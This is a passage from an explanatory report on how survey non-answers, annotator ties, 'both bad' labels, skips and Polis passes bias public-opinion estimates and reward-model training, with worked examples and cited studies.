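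The choice of a plausible range is where this method usually goes wrong. A developer who tries differences of only 1 or 2 points will find that every result is robust. The range should come from outside evidence, such as an experiment with different forms, or from going back to some of the people who declined. If 100 of the 250 answered a follow-up, the margin of error on *N* would be at most about 10 points. Because *N* counts for only a quarter of the total, that adds just 2.5 points of uncertainty to the overall figure, compared with 25 before. (The follow-up has its own non-answers, and those people may be different again.)

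### The objection that imputation invents opinions

All the corrections so far assume that each person who declined has a yes-or-no view. If someone has no view, a model that assigns them a 38% probability of being a supporter attributes to them a view they don't hold. Weighting does the same thing less visibly, since it uses the answers of people who responded to represent those who didn't.

The usual reply is that imputation should be used only for people who have an opinion but don't share it. In *Testing and Imputing Item Nonresponse as Missing Data*, Jackson and Gill tried to separate these people from those with no opinion, using the face-to-face part of the 2012 American National Election Study. Of 2,054 people, 590 gave no substantive answer when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Interviewers then asked which position they would pick if they had to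 choose. Jackson and Gill treated the 462 who picked one as having hidden attitudes and the 128 who still didn't answer as having true non-attitudes.

Jackson and Gill acknowledge that this depends on assumptions they can't prove. Some of the 128 may have been stubborn, and some of the 462 may have answered to please the interviewer. They assume such cases are few, but the second kind is probably more common than they think. The experiments with obscure and invented laws described earlier show that many people without an opinion will pick a side when the question gives them two.

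In their results, people who truly had no opinion were much easier to predict from the survey than people who were hiding one. This makes sense because surveys usually record education and interest in politics, which help explain why someone has no opinion, but rarely record how private or nervous a person is. Ordinary imputation assumes that recorded characteristics account for the missing answers. That assumption is therefore more likely to hold for people who have no opinion to recover than for people who are hiding one.

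Jackson and Gill suggest that researchers consider not imputing answers for people with true non-attitudes. Following this suggestion requires data that most AI consultations don't collect. Researchers have to offer "no opinion" and "prefer not to say" as separate answers, or follow up with people who decline. They also have to measure why people would hide a view, or randomly vary how easy it is to hide one, as in the reminder example.

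Such data would change the result in the two-group example. Suppose a follow-up finds that 10 of the 50 people who declined in group A and 90 of the 200 in group B have no opinion. The other 40 and 110 have opinions they didn't give. If their views match those of the rest of their group, about 24 in A and 42 in B are in favour. Across all 1,000 people, 45% are then in favour, 45% are against and 10% have no opinion. A developer could fairly describe this as an even split, but not as 49% support, because about 40 of the 106 supporters added to reach that figure have no opinion.

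Imputing an answer for everyone is right when the developer wants to predict the outcome of a vote in which everyone must take part, because people without opinions will cast votes too. The developer should then say that the result is a forecast of votes, since it doesn't measure what people value.

### Evidence from real surveys

#### School integration and the New York election

The best-known evidence that dropping non-answers can mislead comes from the 1992 question about school integration mentioned earlier, on which 35.3% of people gave no position. Berinsky (1999, *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*) suspected that some of them opposed government involvement but didn't want to appear racist. People could easily avoid stating a view, because interviewers first asked whether they had been concerned enough about the issue to favour one side.

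Berinsky fitted a selection model with two equations. The first predicted whether people would answer, using their interest in politics, how hard they had been to contact, and their demographics. The second predicted their view, using the same demographics and factors such as party, trust in government and support for equality. The estimate of ρ was 0.75, with a standard error of 0.22, so the people who answered were more supportive than their recorded characteristics would explain. Correcting for this lowered estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%.

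Under the bias formula, a bias of 13.5 points with 35.3% of people missing is correct only if support for government involvement differed by about 38 points (13.5 / 0.353) between people who gave a position and people who didn't. Only about 11% of those who gave no position would have supported it, compared with almost half of those who gave one.

That figure depends on the model's assumption that some factors affect whether people answer but not what they think. The most convincing candidates were three measures of how hard someone was to contact, such as the number of calls before the interview, but none had a detectable effect on whether people answered this question. The model therefore relied largely on political knowledge and how often people discussed politics. Well-informed people may well differ from less-informed people in their views on what the federal government should do about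 schools, even after accounting for party and ideology, and in that case the estimate of ρ would be off. Berinsky found the same general pattern in 1990 and 1994, and in simpler versions of the model, but if the assumption is wrong, it would be wrong in those as well.

A positive ρ doesn't show why people declined to answer. Berinsky takes it as a sign that they were hiding their views, but people who were sincerely torn and leaned against integration when pressed could produce the same correlation.

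Because nobody can check the method's result on school integration, Berinsky also tested it on an election. In 1989 David Dinkins, who was black, ran for mayor of New York against Rudolph Giuliani, who is white. In a poll that ended the day before the vote, 45.9% chose Dinkins, 35.4% chose Giuliani and 14% were undecided. Dinkins had 56.4% among people who chose one of the two, but he won with 51.2%. Berinsky's model gave 55.3% without the correction for selection and 51.8% with it.

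This is impressive, but it is one election, and Berinsky knew the result. It also doesn't show how much of the polling error came from undecided respondents. If they accounted for all of it, only about 21% of them voted for Dinkins. Some people may instead have told the pollster they would vote for Dinkins and then voted for Giuliani or stayed at home. A correction that attributes all such errors to "don't know" answers could produce the right number partly by luck.

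#### Later work

The direction of the bias depends on the topic. In later work on social welfare policy, Berinsky found that people who said "don't know" would have been more supportive of government help than those who answered, so polls made the public look more conservative than it was. Embarrassment explained less of this bias. People with less money and education stood to gain most from such policies but found it harder to form and express a view on them. *Silent Voices* (2005), a review of Berinsky's 2004 book of the same name, quotes his term "exclusion bias" for any case in which polls leave out the preferences of people who say they don't know.

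An AI developer could see both patterns in one consultation. People who don't answer a statement about whether a chatbot should treat religions alike might be opponents who fear disapproval. Those who don't answer one about access to free AI tools might be people who would benefit but find the wording hard to follow. No standard adjustment, such as counting every pass as half a vote against, would be right for both statements.

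Martinez and Ramírez (2025), in *Silent Voices or More than a Feeling*, studied non-answers to questions about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021. They argue that by ignoring people who withheld their feelings, researchers missed some of the ways race, gender and racial attitudes shape opinion about the attack. This supports Berinsky's broader claim that silence on sensitive topics is not random. The study can't confirm the size of his correction, because there was no vote on the attack to compare the answers with.

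#### A plebiscite with a known result

A survey in Slovenia allows a fairer comparison of the methods, because researchers could check them all against the same vote. Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia in December 1990, and anyone who stayed at home counted as a "no". About a month earlier, the survey had asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, to estimate the share for whom both were true. The figures here come from *An Integrated Sensitivity Analysis of the Slovenian Public Opinion Survey Data* by Beunckens, Sotto and colleagues.

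| Method | Estimated "yes" share |
|---|---|
| Drop anyone who didn't answer both questions | 92.9% |
| Assume missing at random, two questions | 89.2% |
| Assume missing at random, with a third question on secession | 88.3% |
| Assume that each gap depends on the missing answer itself | 78.2% |
| Bounds | 69.4% to 90.5% |
| Actual result | 88.5% |

Dropping the non-answers gave a figure outside the bounds because some people answered only one question, and answered it "no". Of these, 32 said they wouldn't vote and 54 said they opposed independence. Under the rules, all 86 would count against independence, whatever their other answer was. They were counted as "no" in the bounds, but dropping the non-answers removed them. A developer makes the same mistake by discarding incomplete questionnaires when a single answer already determines a person's position.

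The methods that assumed missing at random came within a point of the result. Donald Rubin and his colleagues, who first published the analysis in 1995, concluded that the assumption is often reasonable in a careful survey. Beunckens and colleagues, who are more cautious, compared nine models that make different assumptions about the gaps. Four fitted the survey data equally well, but their estimates ranged from 74.1% to 86.7%. For any model in which the gaps depend on the missing answers, another model without that dependence fits exactly as well, so nobody could have worked out in November which model to trust from the survey alone.

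Their follow-up paper, *A multifaceted sensitivity analysis of the Slovenian public opinion survey data* (2009), partly returns to Rubin's position. The models furthest from the actual result depended heavily on a few unusual cases, while the estimates that assumed answers were missing at random hardly changed from one version to the next. Such dependence is a useful warning sign for an analyst who has no election result to check against. But stable estimates can still be wrong, since models that share a wrong assumption can agree closely.

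Those estimates were also accurate partly because errors cancelled out. According to figures that Goetghebeur and colleagues reproduce, the model with three questions predicted that 4.3% of people would count as a "no" by staying at home, but 6.5% did. It must therefore have overestimated the share who would turn out and vote "no", predicting about 7.4% when the actual share was 5%.

#### Cases where dropping changed little

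On many topics, people who don't answer have fairly similar views to those who do. In the 1974 experiment on courts and criminals, the people who said "don't know" only when offered the option made up about 24% of those who would otherwise have taken a side. They were about 6 points less likely than the rest to think the courts were not harsh enough. The formula gives a bias of 0.24 × 6, or a little over one point. Elkjær and Wlezien likewise found an average shift of about a point across eight policies.

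Something similar can hold for people who don't take part at all. Pew Research Center compared a standard sample with one from a more rigorous survey, in which it tried harder to reach people. In the rigorous sample, 47% said they had many people to turn to for help, compared with 41% in the standard one. The samples did not differ clearly on volunteering, church attendance or feeling safe in the neighbourhood after dark. Even the rigorous survey missed some people, so the comparison can't show what the most determined refusers think.

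Rearranging the bias formula lets us compare the cases with the most detailed figures. The third column shows how much people who answered would have to differ from people who didn't to produce the bias in the last column.

| Case | Share without an answer | Implied difference | Bias from dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and criminals, 1974 | 24% | 6 points | 1.3 points |
| Slovenian plebiscite | 25% | 17 points | 4.4 points |
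| New York election | 15% | 35 points | 5.2 points |
| School integration | 35% | 38 points | 13.5 points |

The school integration figure comes from a model and the courts figure from an experiment. The other two figures equate the effect of non-answers with the whole gap between survey and vote, although some people surely changed their minds in between. Even so, the share of people without an answer is a poor guide to the size of the bias. The courts and independence cases had almost the same share of non-answers, but the bias was more than three times as large in one as in the other. The New York poll had the fewest non-answers and still had the second-largest error.

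In the two-group example, the majority disappears once people who declined are 4.8 points less favourable than people who answered (51.2 − 46.4). All four differences in the table are larger, including the one from the case where dropping non-answers did almost no harm.

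## Modelling ties, indecision and skips in annotation data

The bounds and corrections in the previous section suit a single question put to many people. Annotation usually involves thousands of pairs of AI responses, with only one person or a few judging each pair. If the only label for a pair is a skip, its bounds run from 0% to 100%. Developers therefore fit one model to all the pairs, and how they can use a tie or a skip depends on which answers that model allows.

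### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength. If response A has strength *a* and response B has strength *b*, then

P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The reward model's score for a response is the logarithm of its strength. If response A has strength *a* = 4 and response B has strength *b* = 1, people choose A 80% of the time, and the scores differ by log 4, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

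The model's probabilities of A winning and B winning always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a tie. It gives two equally strong responses a half chance each, which describes a person who picks at random rather than one who declines to pick. A developer with tied labels therefore has to drop them or adapt them to the model. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) notes that rankings of language models commonly count a tie as half a win for each side.

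The model also depends only on the gap between scores. Adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change any probability, so two excellent responses look the same as two dreadful ones with the same gap.

### Two models with room for a tie

In 1967 Rao and Kupper suggested that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived gap falls below a threshold. If ν is *e* raised to the power of that threshold, then

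P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + ν*b*),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)*ab* / [(*a* + ν*b*)(*b* + ν*a*)].

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at *a*/*b* however many ties there are, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This gives

P(A wins) = *a* / (*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*)),

P(tie) = 2ν√(*ab*) / (*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*)).

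In both models a larger ν means more ties. Rao and Kupper's model reduces to Bradley-Terry when ν is 1, and Davidson's does when ν is 0. (Some works, including *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), write Davidson's formula without the 2, so their ν is twice as large for the same share of ties.)

The table applies each model to the example with strengths of 4 and 1. It sets ν to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so equally strong responses tie half the time.

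| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share if ties are dropped | A's share if ties are split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | none | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Rao-Kupper | 57.1% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 88.1% | 74.7% |
| Davidson | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 80% | 66.7% |

If annotators behave as Davidson assumed, a developer can drop the ties and still recover the right strengths. If they have a threshold, as Rao and Kupper assumed, dropping ties makes A look stronger than it is. In both cases, splitting ties makes A look weaker than it is. To find out which model fits better, a developer needs tie labels on many different pairs, because either model can match the results for a single pair exactly.

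If the form has no tie option, the ties turn into forced picks. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model and choose at random whenever they would have declared a tie. For a true score gap *d*, a Bradley-Terry model learns the gap

*d* + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)*e*^(−*d*)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν*e*^(−*d*))].

In the example, the learned gap is 1.08 instead of 1.39. The stronger response still scores higher, but every gap shrinks, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

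This result depends on forced picks being random, and in the kidney experiment described earlier they apparently weren't. About 71% of the coin-flip votes there would have gone to the more popular patient. If 71% of the ties here went to A, A would win 82% of the forced choices and the learned gap would be 1.52, slightly too large. A developer who wrongly assumes the picks were random when correcting the scores could make them worse.

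### Training on ties

Many developers discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote Meta's Llama 3 developers, who kept pairs in which one response was clearly better and discarded pairs of similar responses. The Llama 3 developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Standard DPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

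Chen and colleagues tested whether ties need to be discarded, using translation and summarisation. When they added closely matched pairs to standard DPO, with one response in each labelled the winner, the results got worse. When they instead labelled those pairs as ties and replaced Bradley-Terry with either tie model, the results matched training on clear pairs alone. The trained models also stayed closer to the original model, which developers usually want because large departures can damage other abilities.

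A model trained without ties can develop strong preferences where none exist. In the translation test, standard DPO trained on clear pairs produced score gaps on closely matched pairs with a standard deviation of 13.2, larger than its average gap of 8.2 on clear pairs. With the Rao-Kupper version, the standard deviation on matched pairs fell to 1.3. However, these experiments used automatic scores to label ties, so they don't show how well the method works on ties that people declare.

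Liu, Ge and Zhu also had no ties labelled by humans, so they used two language models to mark tied pairs in a dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. One model marked 847 and the other marked 3,553. This fourfold difference suggests that what counts as a tie depends heavily on the judge.

Work on images and video has since used ties from human annotators. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a video reward model with a tie model because plain Bradley-Terry often gave tied videos sizeable score gaps. The tie model kept those gaps near zero and preserved large gaps for decisive wins. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, assumed that tied images often have opposite strengths, for example when one follows the instruction better and the other looks better. It turned each such tie into two training examples, with a different image as the winner in each, and reported smoother training and more consistent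 gains. For a single overall score, though, using two opposite labels has the same effect as counting the tie as half a win for each image, since both methods push the score gap towards zero. A model needs a separate score for each quality to learn the trade-off between them.

Other recent methods suggest that ties matter less in some settings. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with counting them as half a win for each option when training models of simulated environments such as mazes and puzzles. The differences were small and neither approach was consistently better, but a program supplied the preferences and declared a tie only when two options had exactly the same error. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) rank several responses at once and place tied or incomparable ones in the same layer. Training ignores the comparison between two tied responses but still compares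 each with better or worse ones. This loses less information than discarding the responses, but it treats a real tie and a hard comparison alike.

#### Ties made on purpose

Developers can also create ties to correct a reward model's biases. For example, if annotators tend to prefer longer responses, the model may learn to reward length itself. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred response, change a feature that shouldn't matter while keeping the substance, and train the model to treat the two versions as equal.

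Some of these ties are more useful than others. In the simplified model that Moya and colleagues analyse, the size of a tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the current score gap between the two versions. A tie has no effect if the gap is already zero, and a gap of 2 has almost eight times the effect of a gap of 0.2. They therefore select the ties with the largest gaps, or use an estimate of each tie's effect that takes more computation. Both methods needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on irrelevant features by about the same amount.

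The same selection is riskier with ties that annotators declare. A large score gap on such a pair may mean that the model is wrong or that the annotator pressed "tie" without reading. A developer could send those pairs to a second annotator before training on them.

#### How common ties should be

Developers often set ν by hand. Liu, Ge and Zhu used 5 in their main experiments, which implies that two equally good responses tie two thirds of the time. Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two unnamed models, suggest a lower value. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that 11.4% of votes there were ties in a typical pairing of models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. This rise supports the assumption that ties are more common when the difference is small, but a tie rate of 21.1% corresponds to a ν of only about 1.5 in Rao and Kupper's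 formula.

These figures compare whole models, and two models that are equally good on average can still give very different answers to a particular question. So equally good responses probably tie more often than 21% of the time. A developer who has tie labels can estimate ν from them along with the scores, rather than guess it.

### The kidney experiments

All these models assume that people decline to choose because the options are close in value. McElfresh and colleagues tested that assumption in two online studies of who should receive a kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children.

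In the first study, described earlier, about 71% of the coin flips seem to have come from people who leaned towards the more popular patient. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patients received 83.4% of the votes. Applying that share to the 930 votes of the group that could flip a coin gives these patients about 776 votes. They had already received 581, so the other 195 must have come from the 275 coin flips.

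That average hides large differences between questions:

| | Popular patient | Other patient | Coin | Popular share, coins dropped | Coins split | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 questions | 581 | 74 | 275 | 88.7% | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| Question 1 | 31 | 5 | 26 | 86.1% | 71.0% | 63.3% |
| Question 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 81.5% | 63.7% | 90.0% |

By the same calculation, about 97% of the people who chose the coin on question 10 would have picked the popular patient, compared with about 32% on question 1. These estimates are rough because each is based on a few dozen people, but the one for question 10 is too far from 50% to be chance. A developer can't take the 71% from this study and apply it to every tie.

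Question 10 resembles an example from McElfresh and colleagues in which two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Most people preferred to flip a coin, but when forced to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. A system trained on the forced choices would learn a strong rule against people who drink slightly more, even though most participants would have preferred not to apply one.

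McElfresh and colleagues reject the hypotheses that dropping or splitting the coin flips reproduces the forced choices (*p* < 0.01 in each case). Their tests overstate the certainty because they treat all the votes as independent, although each person cast 15. The treatment of coin flips never changed the winner, since the same patient was more popular in both groups on every question. Their treatment matters more for a reward model, which learns from the size of a majority as well as its direction.

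#### Five models of indecision

McElfresh and colleagues then turned several explanations of indecision into formulas. A person assigns a score *S* to each possible answer, where 1 means choosing patient *i*, 2 means choosing patient *j*, and 0 means flipping the coin. Random noise affects the scores, so the probability of answer *k* is

P(*k*) = *e*^(*S*ₖ) / (*e*^(*S*₀) + *e*^(*S*₁) + *e*^(*S*₂)).

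The models differ in how they calculate the scores. In the table, *u*(*i*) is the value the person places on giving patient *i* the kidney, and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. Swapping the two patients gives the score for choosing *j*.

| Model | Score for choosing *i* | Score for the coin | The coin is more likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*) | λ | The patients have similar value |
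| Large difference | *u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*) | Twice the gap between *u*(*i*) and *u*(*j*), minus λ | The patients have very different value |
| Both low | *u*(*i*) | λ | Neither patient is valued highly |
| Both high | *u*(*i*) | Twice the lower of *u*(*i*) and *u*(*j*), minus λ | Both patients are valued highly |
| Conflict | *i*'s advantage over *j* on the feature where *i* does worst | λ | Each patient is better in some respect |

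The small-difference model is Davidson's tie model in another notation, with scores twice as large as *u* and 2ν equal to *e*^λ. It treats two good options and two bad ones alike. When λ is 1, it predicts a coin flip 58% of the time whether both options have a value of 0 or both have a value of 2. The both-low model predicts 58% when the values are 0 but only 16% when they are 2, and the both-high model predicts the reverse. An annotation form that separates "both good" from "both bad" records this difference.

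#### Which model fitted

The second study had new participants and randomly generated patients. After excluding people who failed attention checks, McElfresh and colleagues had 132 people who were allowed to flip a coin and 132 who were not. From the first group, they dropped 26 people who never flipped it. Each person answered 40 questions, and the researchers fitted every model to 20 of the answers and tested it on the other 20. They compared the five models with a standard logit model, random answering and a small neural network.

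The table shows how many people each model predicted best. The last two columns give the probability the model typically assigned to a person's actual answer in the test.

| Model | Best for, coin allowed (106 people) | Best for, forced choice (132 people) | Typical probability, coin allowed | Typical probability, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 | 43% | 63% |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 | 41% | 63% |
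| Both low | 8 | 1 | 41% | 57% |
| Both high | 22 | 1 | 44% | 58% |
| Conflict | 0 | 2 | 39% | 56% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 | 41% | 58% |
| Random | 1 | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 | 32% | 61% |

McElfresh and colleagues show that Davidson's assumption isn't clearly the best description of most people. They also conclude that no single model suits everyone, but the differences between models are small, and 20 answers per person are too few to measure them well. A person's 20 test answers are typically only about 1.5 times as probable under the both-high model as under the small-difference model. Even if everyone followed the same model, different models would fit different people best by chance.

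The coin always gave one of the patients the kidney, so it was a poor way to express that neither was good enough. The weak result for the both-low model may therefore not carry over to chatbot responses, where a developer can reject both. The researchers also limited the weight of each patient feature to between −1 and 1. The two difference models count the gap between patients twice, once in favour of *i* and once against *j*, so they can represent stronger preferences within that limit. This may explain part of their lead over the standard logit in the forced-choice group.

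McElfresh and colleagues also tested how well the models predict a group's answers, which a developer needs when training one reward model for many annotators. They fitted the models to 100 people and predicted the answers of the whole sample. When people could choose the coin, the small-difference model alone did as well as a mixture of two models, assigning a typical probability of about 42% to the actual answers. The neural network reached 46% but didn't explain why people declined. On this evidence, Davidson's model is a reasonable default for predicting how often a group will decline, but a poor guide to an individual's reasons.

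### "Unsure", "both bad" and skip buttons

Datasets differ in the answers they allow annotators to give. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, examined a sample of Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpful and harmless responses, in which every pair has a chosen and a rejected response. In some pairs both responses gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat in exams, and in others both were wrong or irrelevant. Yeh and colleagues argue that without a "both are bad" option, the original annotators had to choose at random or rely on trivial details.

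They inferred this from reading the examples and did not run an experiment that added the option. If they are right, choices based on trivial details are more dangerous than random ones. Random picks between two harmful responses roughly cancel out over many pairs, but if annotators consistently pick the longer or more polite one, the reward model learns to prefer long or polite harmful advice. Even random picks don't teach the model that both responses are unacceptable.

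Letting annotators say that both responses are bad is only useful if the developer keeps those answers separate in the analysis. Chatbot Arena has had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", but its published ranking code has counted both as ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu let the language models that judged their results answer "Neither" or "Both", then calculated win rates from clear wins and losses only. That is a reasonable way to find out which system wins more often, but the win rate doesn't show how often both fail.

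*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recalculated the Chatbot Arena results with ties dropped, split evenly, or counted against one side. Including ties tended to shrink the smallest differences between models, making it harder to establish which model is better. Results that exclude ties are therefore a best case for telling models apart.

An annotator may also reject every response because none is the kind they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that four responses sampled from a language model in the usual way included at least one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. When a model was prompted to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. If many annotators choose "none of these", a developer should look at how the responses were produced before adjusting the reward model.

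Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Annotators chose one of four responses and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The explanations may reveal that someone chose the least bad response, which the choice alone can't show. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can also see whether a response with few votes has a small group of committed supporters.

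Averages can hide the same information. Xu and colleagues distinguish a tie, in which one person values two responses equally, from disagreement between people. Response A's average share is 50% whether ten annotators all declare a tie between A and B or five prefer A and five prefer B. In the first case no one minds which response is chosen, but in the second either choice disappoints half the group. NVIDIA originally published only the average of annotators' scores in its HelpSteer2 dataset, but later released the individual ratings.

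### Paying people to skip honestly

Annotators paid per completed label lose income by skipping, so they may rarely skip even when they are guessing. If skips pay the same as labels, the fastest way to earn money is to skip everything.

In 2015 Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou proposed a payment rule for tasks with correct answers. The developer mixes in questions it already knows the answers to and calculates a bonus from those. Each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, where *T* is how confident the developer wants people to be before they answer. Each skip leaves the bonus unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

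Suppose *T* is 0.75, so that a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 4/3. An annotator who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8 times the current bonus by answering, which is less than they would keep by skipping. One who is 90% sure can expect 1.2 times the bonus and should answer. (With two options, *T* has to be above 0.5, because anyone can be right half the time by guessing.)

Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that gives people the right incentive and pays only the minimum to someone who gets every attempted check question wrong. In their experiments, error rates fell and costs did not rise. However, people lose the whole bonus after one mistake, so cautious people may skip questions they could have answered.

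The rule works for questions such as whether a response contains a factual error. It fails for value judgments, which have no answer key, and using the majority's view as the key would reward dishonesty. An annotator who prefers response B but believes that 80% of others prefer A can expect 0.27 times the bonus for answering honestly, the full bonus for skipping, and 1.07 times the bonus for pretending to prefer A.

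For preferences, making pay independent of the answer is safer. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and controlled quality through training, attention tests and checks of written explanations. Hourly pay removes the financial penalty for skipping, but a developer still has to watch for people who skip nearly everything.

### When some items attract more skips

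Skips do more damage when the developer uses *active learning*, in which an algorithm selects the items to label next, usually those for which the model's predictions are most uncertain. If annotators tend to skip those items, the predictions stay uncertain and the algorithm keeps selecting them.

In *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (2023), Robinson, Tax and colleagues simulated unanswered label requests using four artificial datasets. The algorithm requested labels for 10 items in each of 50 rounds, and about 30% of items were expected to get an answer. The model still improved when missing labels were spread evenly, though often more slowly. It stopped improving or even got worse when they were concentrated among certain kinds of item, each with only a one in a thousand chance of an answer.

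Robinson and colleagues' correction multiplies how informative a label would be by the probability of getting one. Suppose a label on a disputed medical question scores 0.9 for informativeness but has a 5% chance of arriving, while one on a travel question scores 0.4 and has an 80% chance. The expected values are 0.045 and 0.32, so the algorithm chooses the travel question. Because the probabilities are estimates, the researchers use a figure from the top of the plausible range, which keeps the algorithm from dropping items too early when it has little data on them.

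With the strongest of the selection methods Robinson and colleagues tried, the correction substantially improved results on three of the four datasets. It also helped on real data from an online shop, where a "label" depended on whether a user clicked an advertisement. They did not try to correct for non-answers that depend on something the developer hasn't recorded.

The correction has a serious drawback for human values because it steers requests away from the questions people avoid, which may include the most contested ones. A reward model could then become very accurate on travel advice while learning almost nothing about end-of-life care. A developer can limit this by reserving a fixed share of requests for often-skipped topics and asking some of the people who skip them why.

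### What to store with each label

To make any of these distinctions later, the developer has to record more than which response won. The most important thing to record is the exact set of options on the form, since choosing "A" means something different when "tie" was available. "Tie", "both bad", "unsure" and "skip" also need separate codes, because a developer can merge codes later but can't separate answers that were recorded under the same one.

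The record should include both responses in the order shown and the models that produced them. Annotators may favour whichever response comes first, and a 1977 version of Davidson's model can correct for this if the order is known. With a pseudonymous code for each annotator, researchers can find people who skip unusually often and repeat the group audit described earlier. Recording the time taken, stated certainty and payment rule helps identify careless answers.

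Developers should also log requests that produced no label. If a dataset contains only completed labels, an item that nine people skipped and one answered looks the same as an item that only one person saw.

### Training on a non-answer, modelling it or leaving it out

The right treatment depends on what the non-answer says about the responses.

| Non-answer | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Tie" or "both good" | Train on it with a tie model | It is evidence that the scores should be close |
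| "Both bad" | Model acceptability as well as preference | A tie model would ignore the low quality |
| "Unsure" | Predict it separately, and send some pairs to better-informed annotators | It describes the annotator's knowledge more than the responses |
| Skip with no reason | Leave it out of the scores, but use it to estimate the chance of an answer | Its meaning is unknown |
| Objection to the task | Leave it out of the scores and report it to whoever sets the policy | A different score for either response wouldn't resolve it |
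| Technical fault | Leave it out | It has nothing to do with the responses |

Under the both-low model, a developer can train on "both bad" answers by adding an imaginary third option with a fixed score of 0, which stands for the minimum acceptable response, and treating "both bad" as a win for that option. If both real responses score −2, the predicted chance of "both bad" is 79%, compared with 6% if both score 2. Because zero now has a meaning, the developer can tell when even the best available response isn't good enough. This only works if the form consistently offers "both bad" and annotators roughly agree on what is acceptable.

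Before choosing how to treat non-answers, a developer can train the model with and without them and compare the two versions on new data. The test data must include ties, because testing only on clear pairs can favour the model that is less accurate overall. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, standard DPO trained on clear pairs correctly identified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of ties, for an overall accuracy of 60%. The Rao-Kupper version identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties, for an overall accuracy of 73%.

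## Counting passes in public input processes

A developer training a reward model can leave unexplained skips out of the scores, but the consultation platform Polis always counts a pass. A pass affects which group a participant belongs to, how a statement scores and how often other people see the statement.

### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns agree, disagree and pass votes into opinion groups.

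1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0.
2. It removes participants with fewer than seven votes. If a remaining participant never voted on a statement, it fills the blank with that statement's average vote.
3. It runs principal component analysis, a standard method for simplifying large tables, to find the two directions in which participants differ most. This gives each participant a position on a flat map.
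4. People with few votes land near the centre, because most of their row consists of averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each position by √(*C*/*V*), where *C* is the number of statements and *V* is how many the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves twice as far out.
5. It sorts the positions into between two and five groups. It chooses the number that best separates the groups while keeping the members of each close together.

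Scoring a pass as zero moves a participant on the map, even though zero looks neutral. Suppose 70 people agree with a statement (1), 10 disagree (−1) and 20 pass (0), so the average is 0.6. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting that average from every entry, which turns each pass into −0.6.

| Response | Value in the table | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1 | 0.4 |
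| Never voted | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pass | 0 | −0.6 |
| Disagree | −1 | −1.6 |

Passing on a statement therefore moves a participant towards the people who hold the minority view on it. If most statements in a consultation are popular, people who often pass may end up in the same group as people who often disagree, whatever their views.

### Passes and statements never shown

Polis stores a pass differently from a missing vote. In the downloaded table, a pass appears as 0, while a statement the participant didn't vote on is blank, according to *Export*, a help page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis.

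The distinction is easy to lose after that. The downloadable summary of statements lists agreements and disagreements but not passes, so an analyst who calculates support from it will drop the passes, perhaps without noticing. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* includes a picture of a full vote table in which yellow stands for both "pass" and "did not see". The project's *Votes* calls the table binary, although it has three values.

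Confusing passes with blanks can change a result greatly. Suppose that of 100 people, 50 agree with a statement, 10 disagree, 20 pass and 20 never see it, leaving a blank. Agreement is 62.5% of those who responded (50 of 80). It falls to 50% if the analyst counts blanks as passes (50 of 100) and rises to 83% if the analyst counts passes as blanks (50 of 60).

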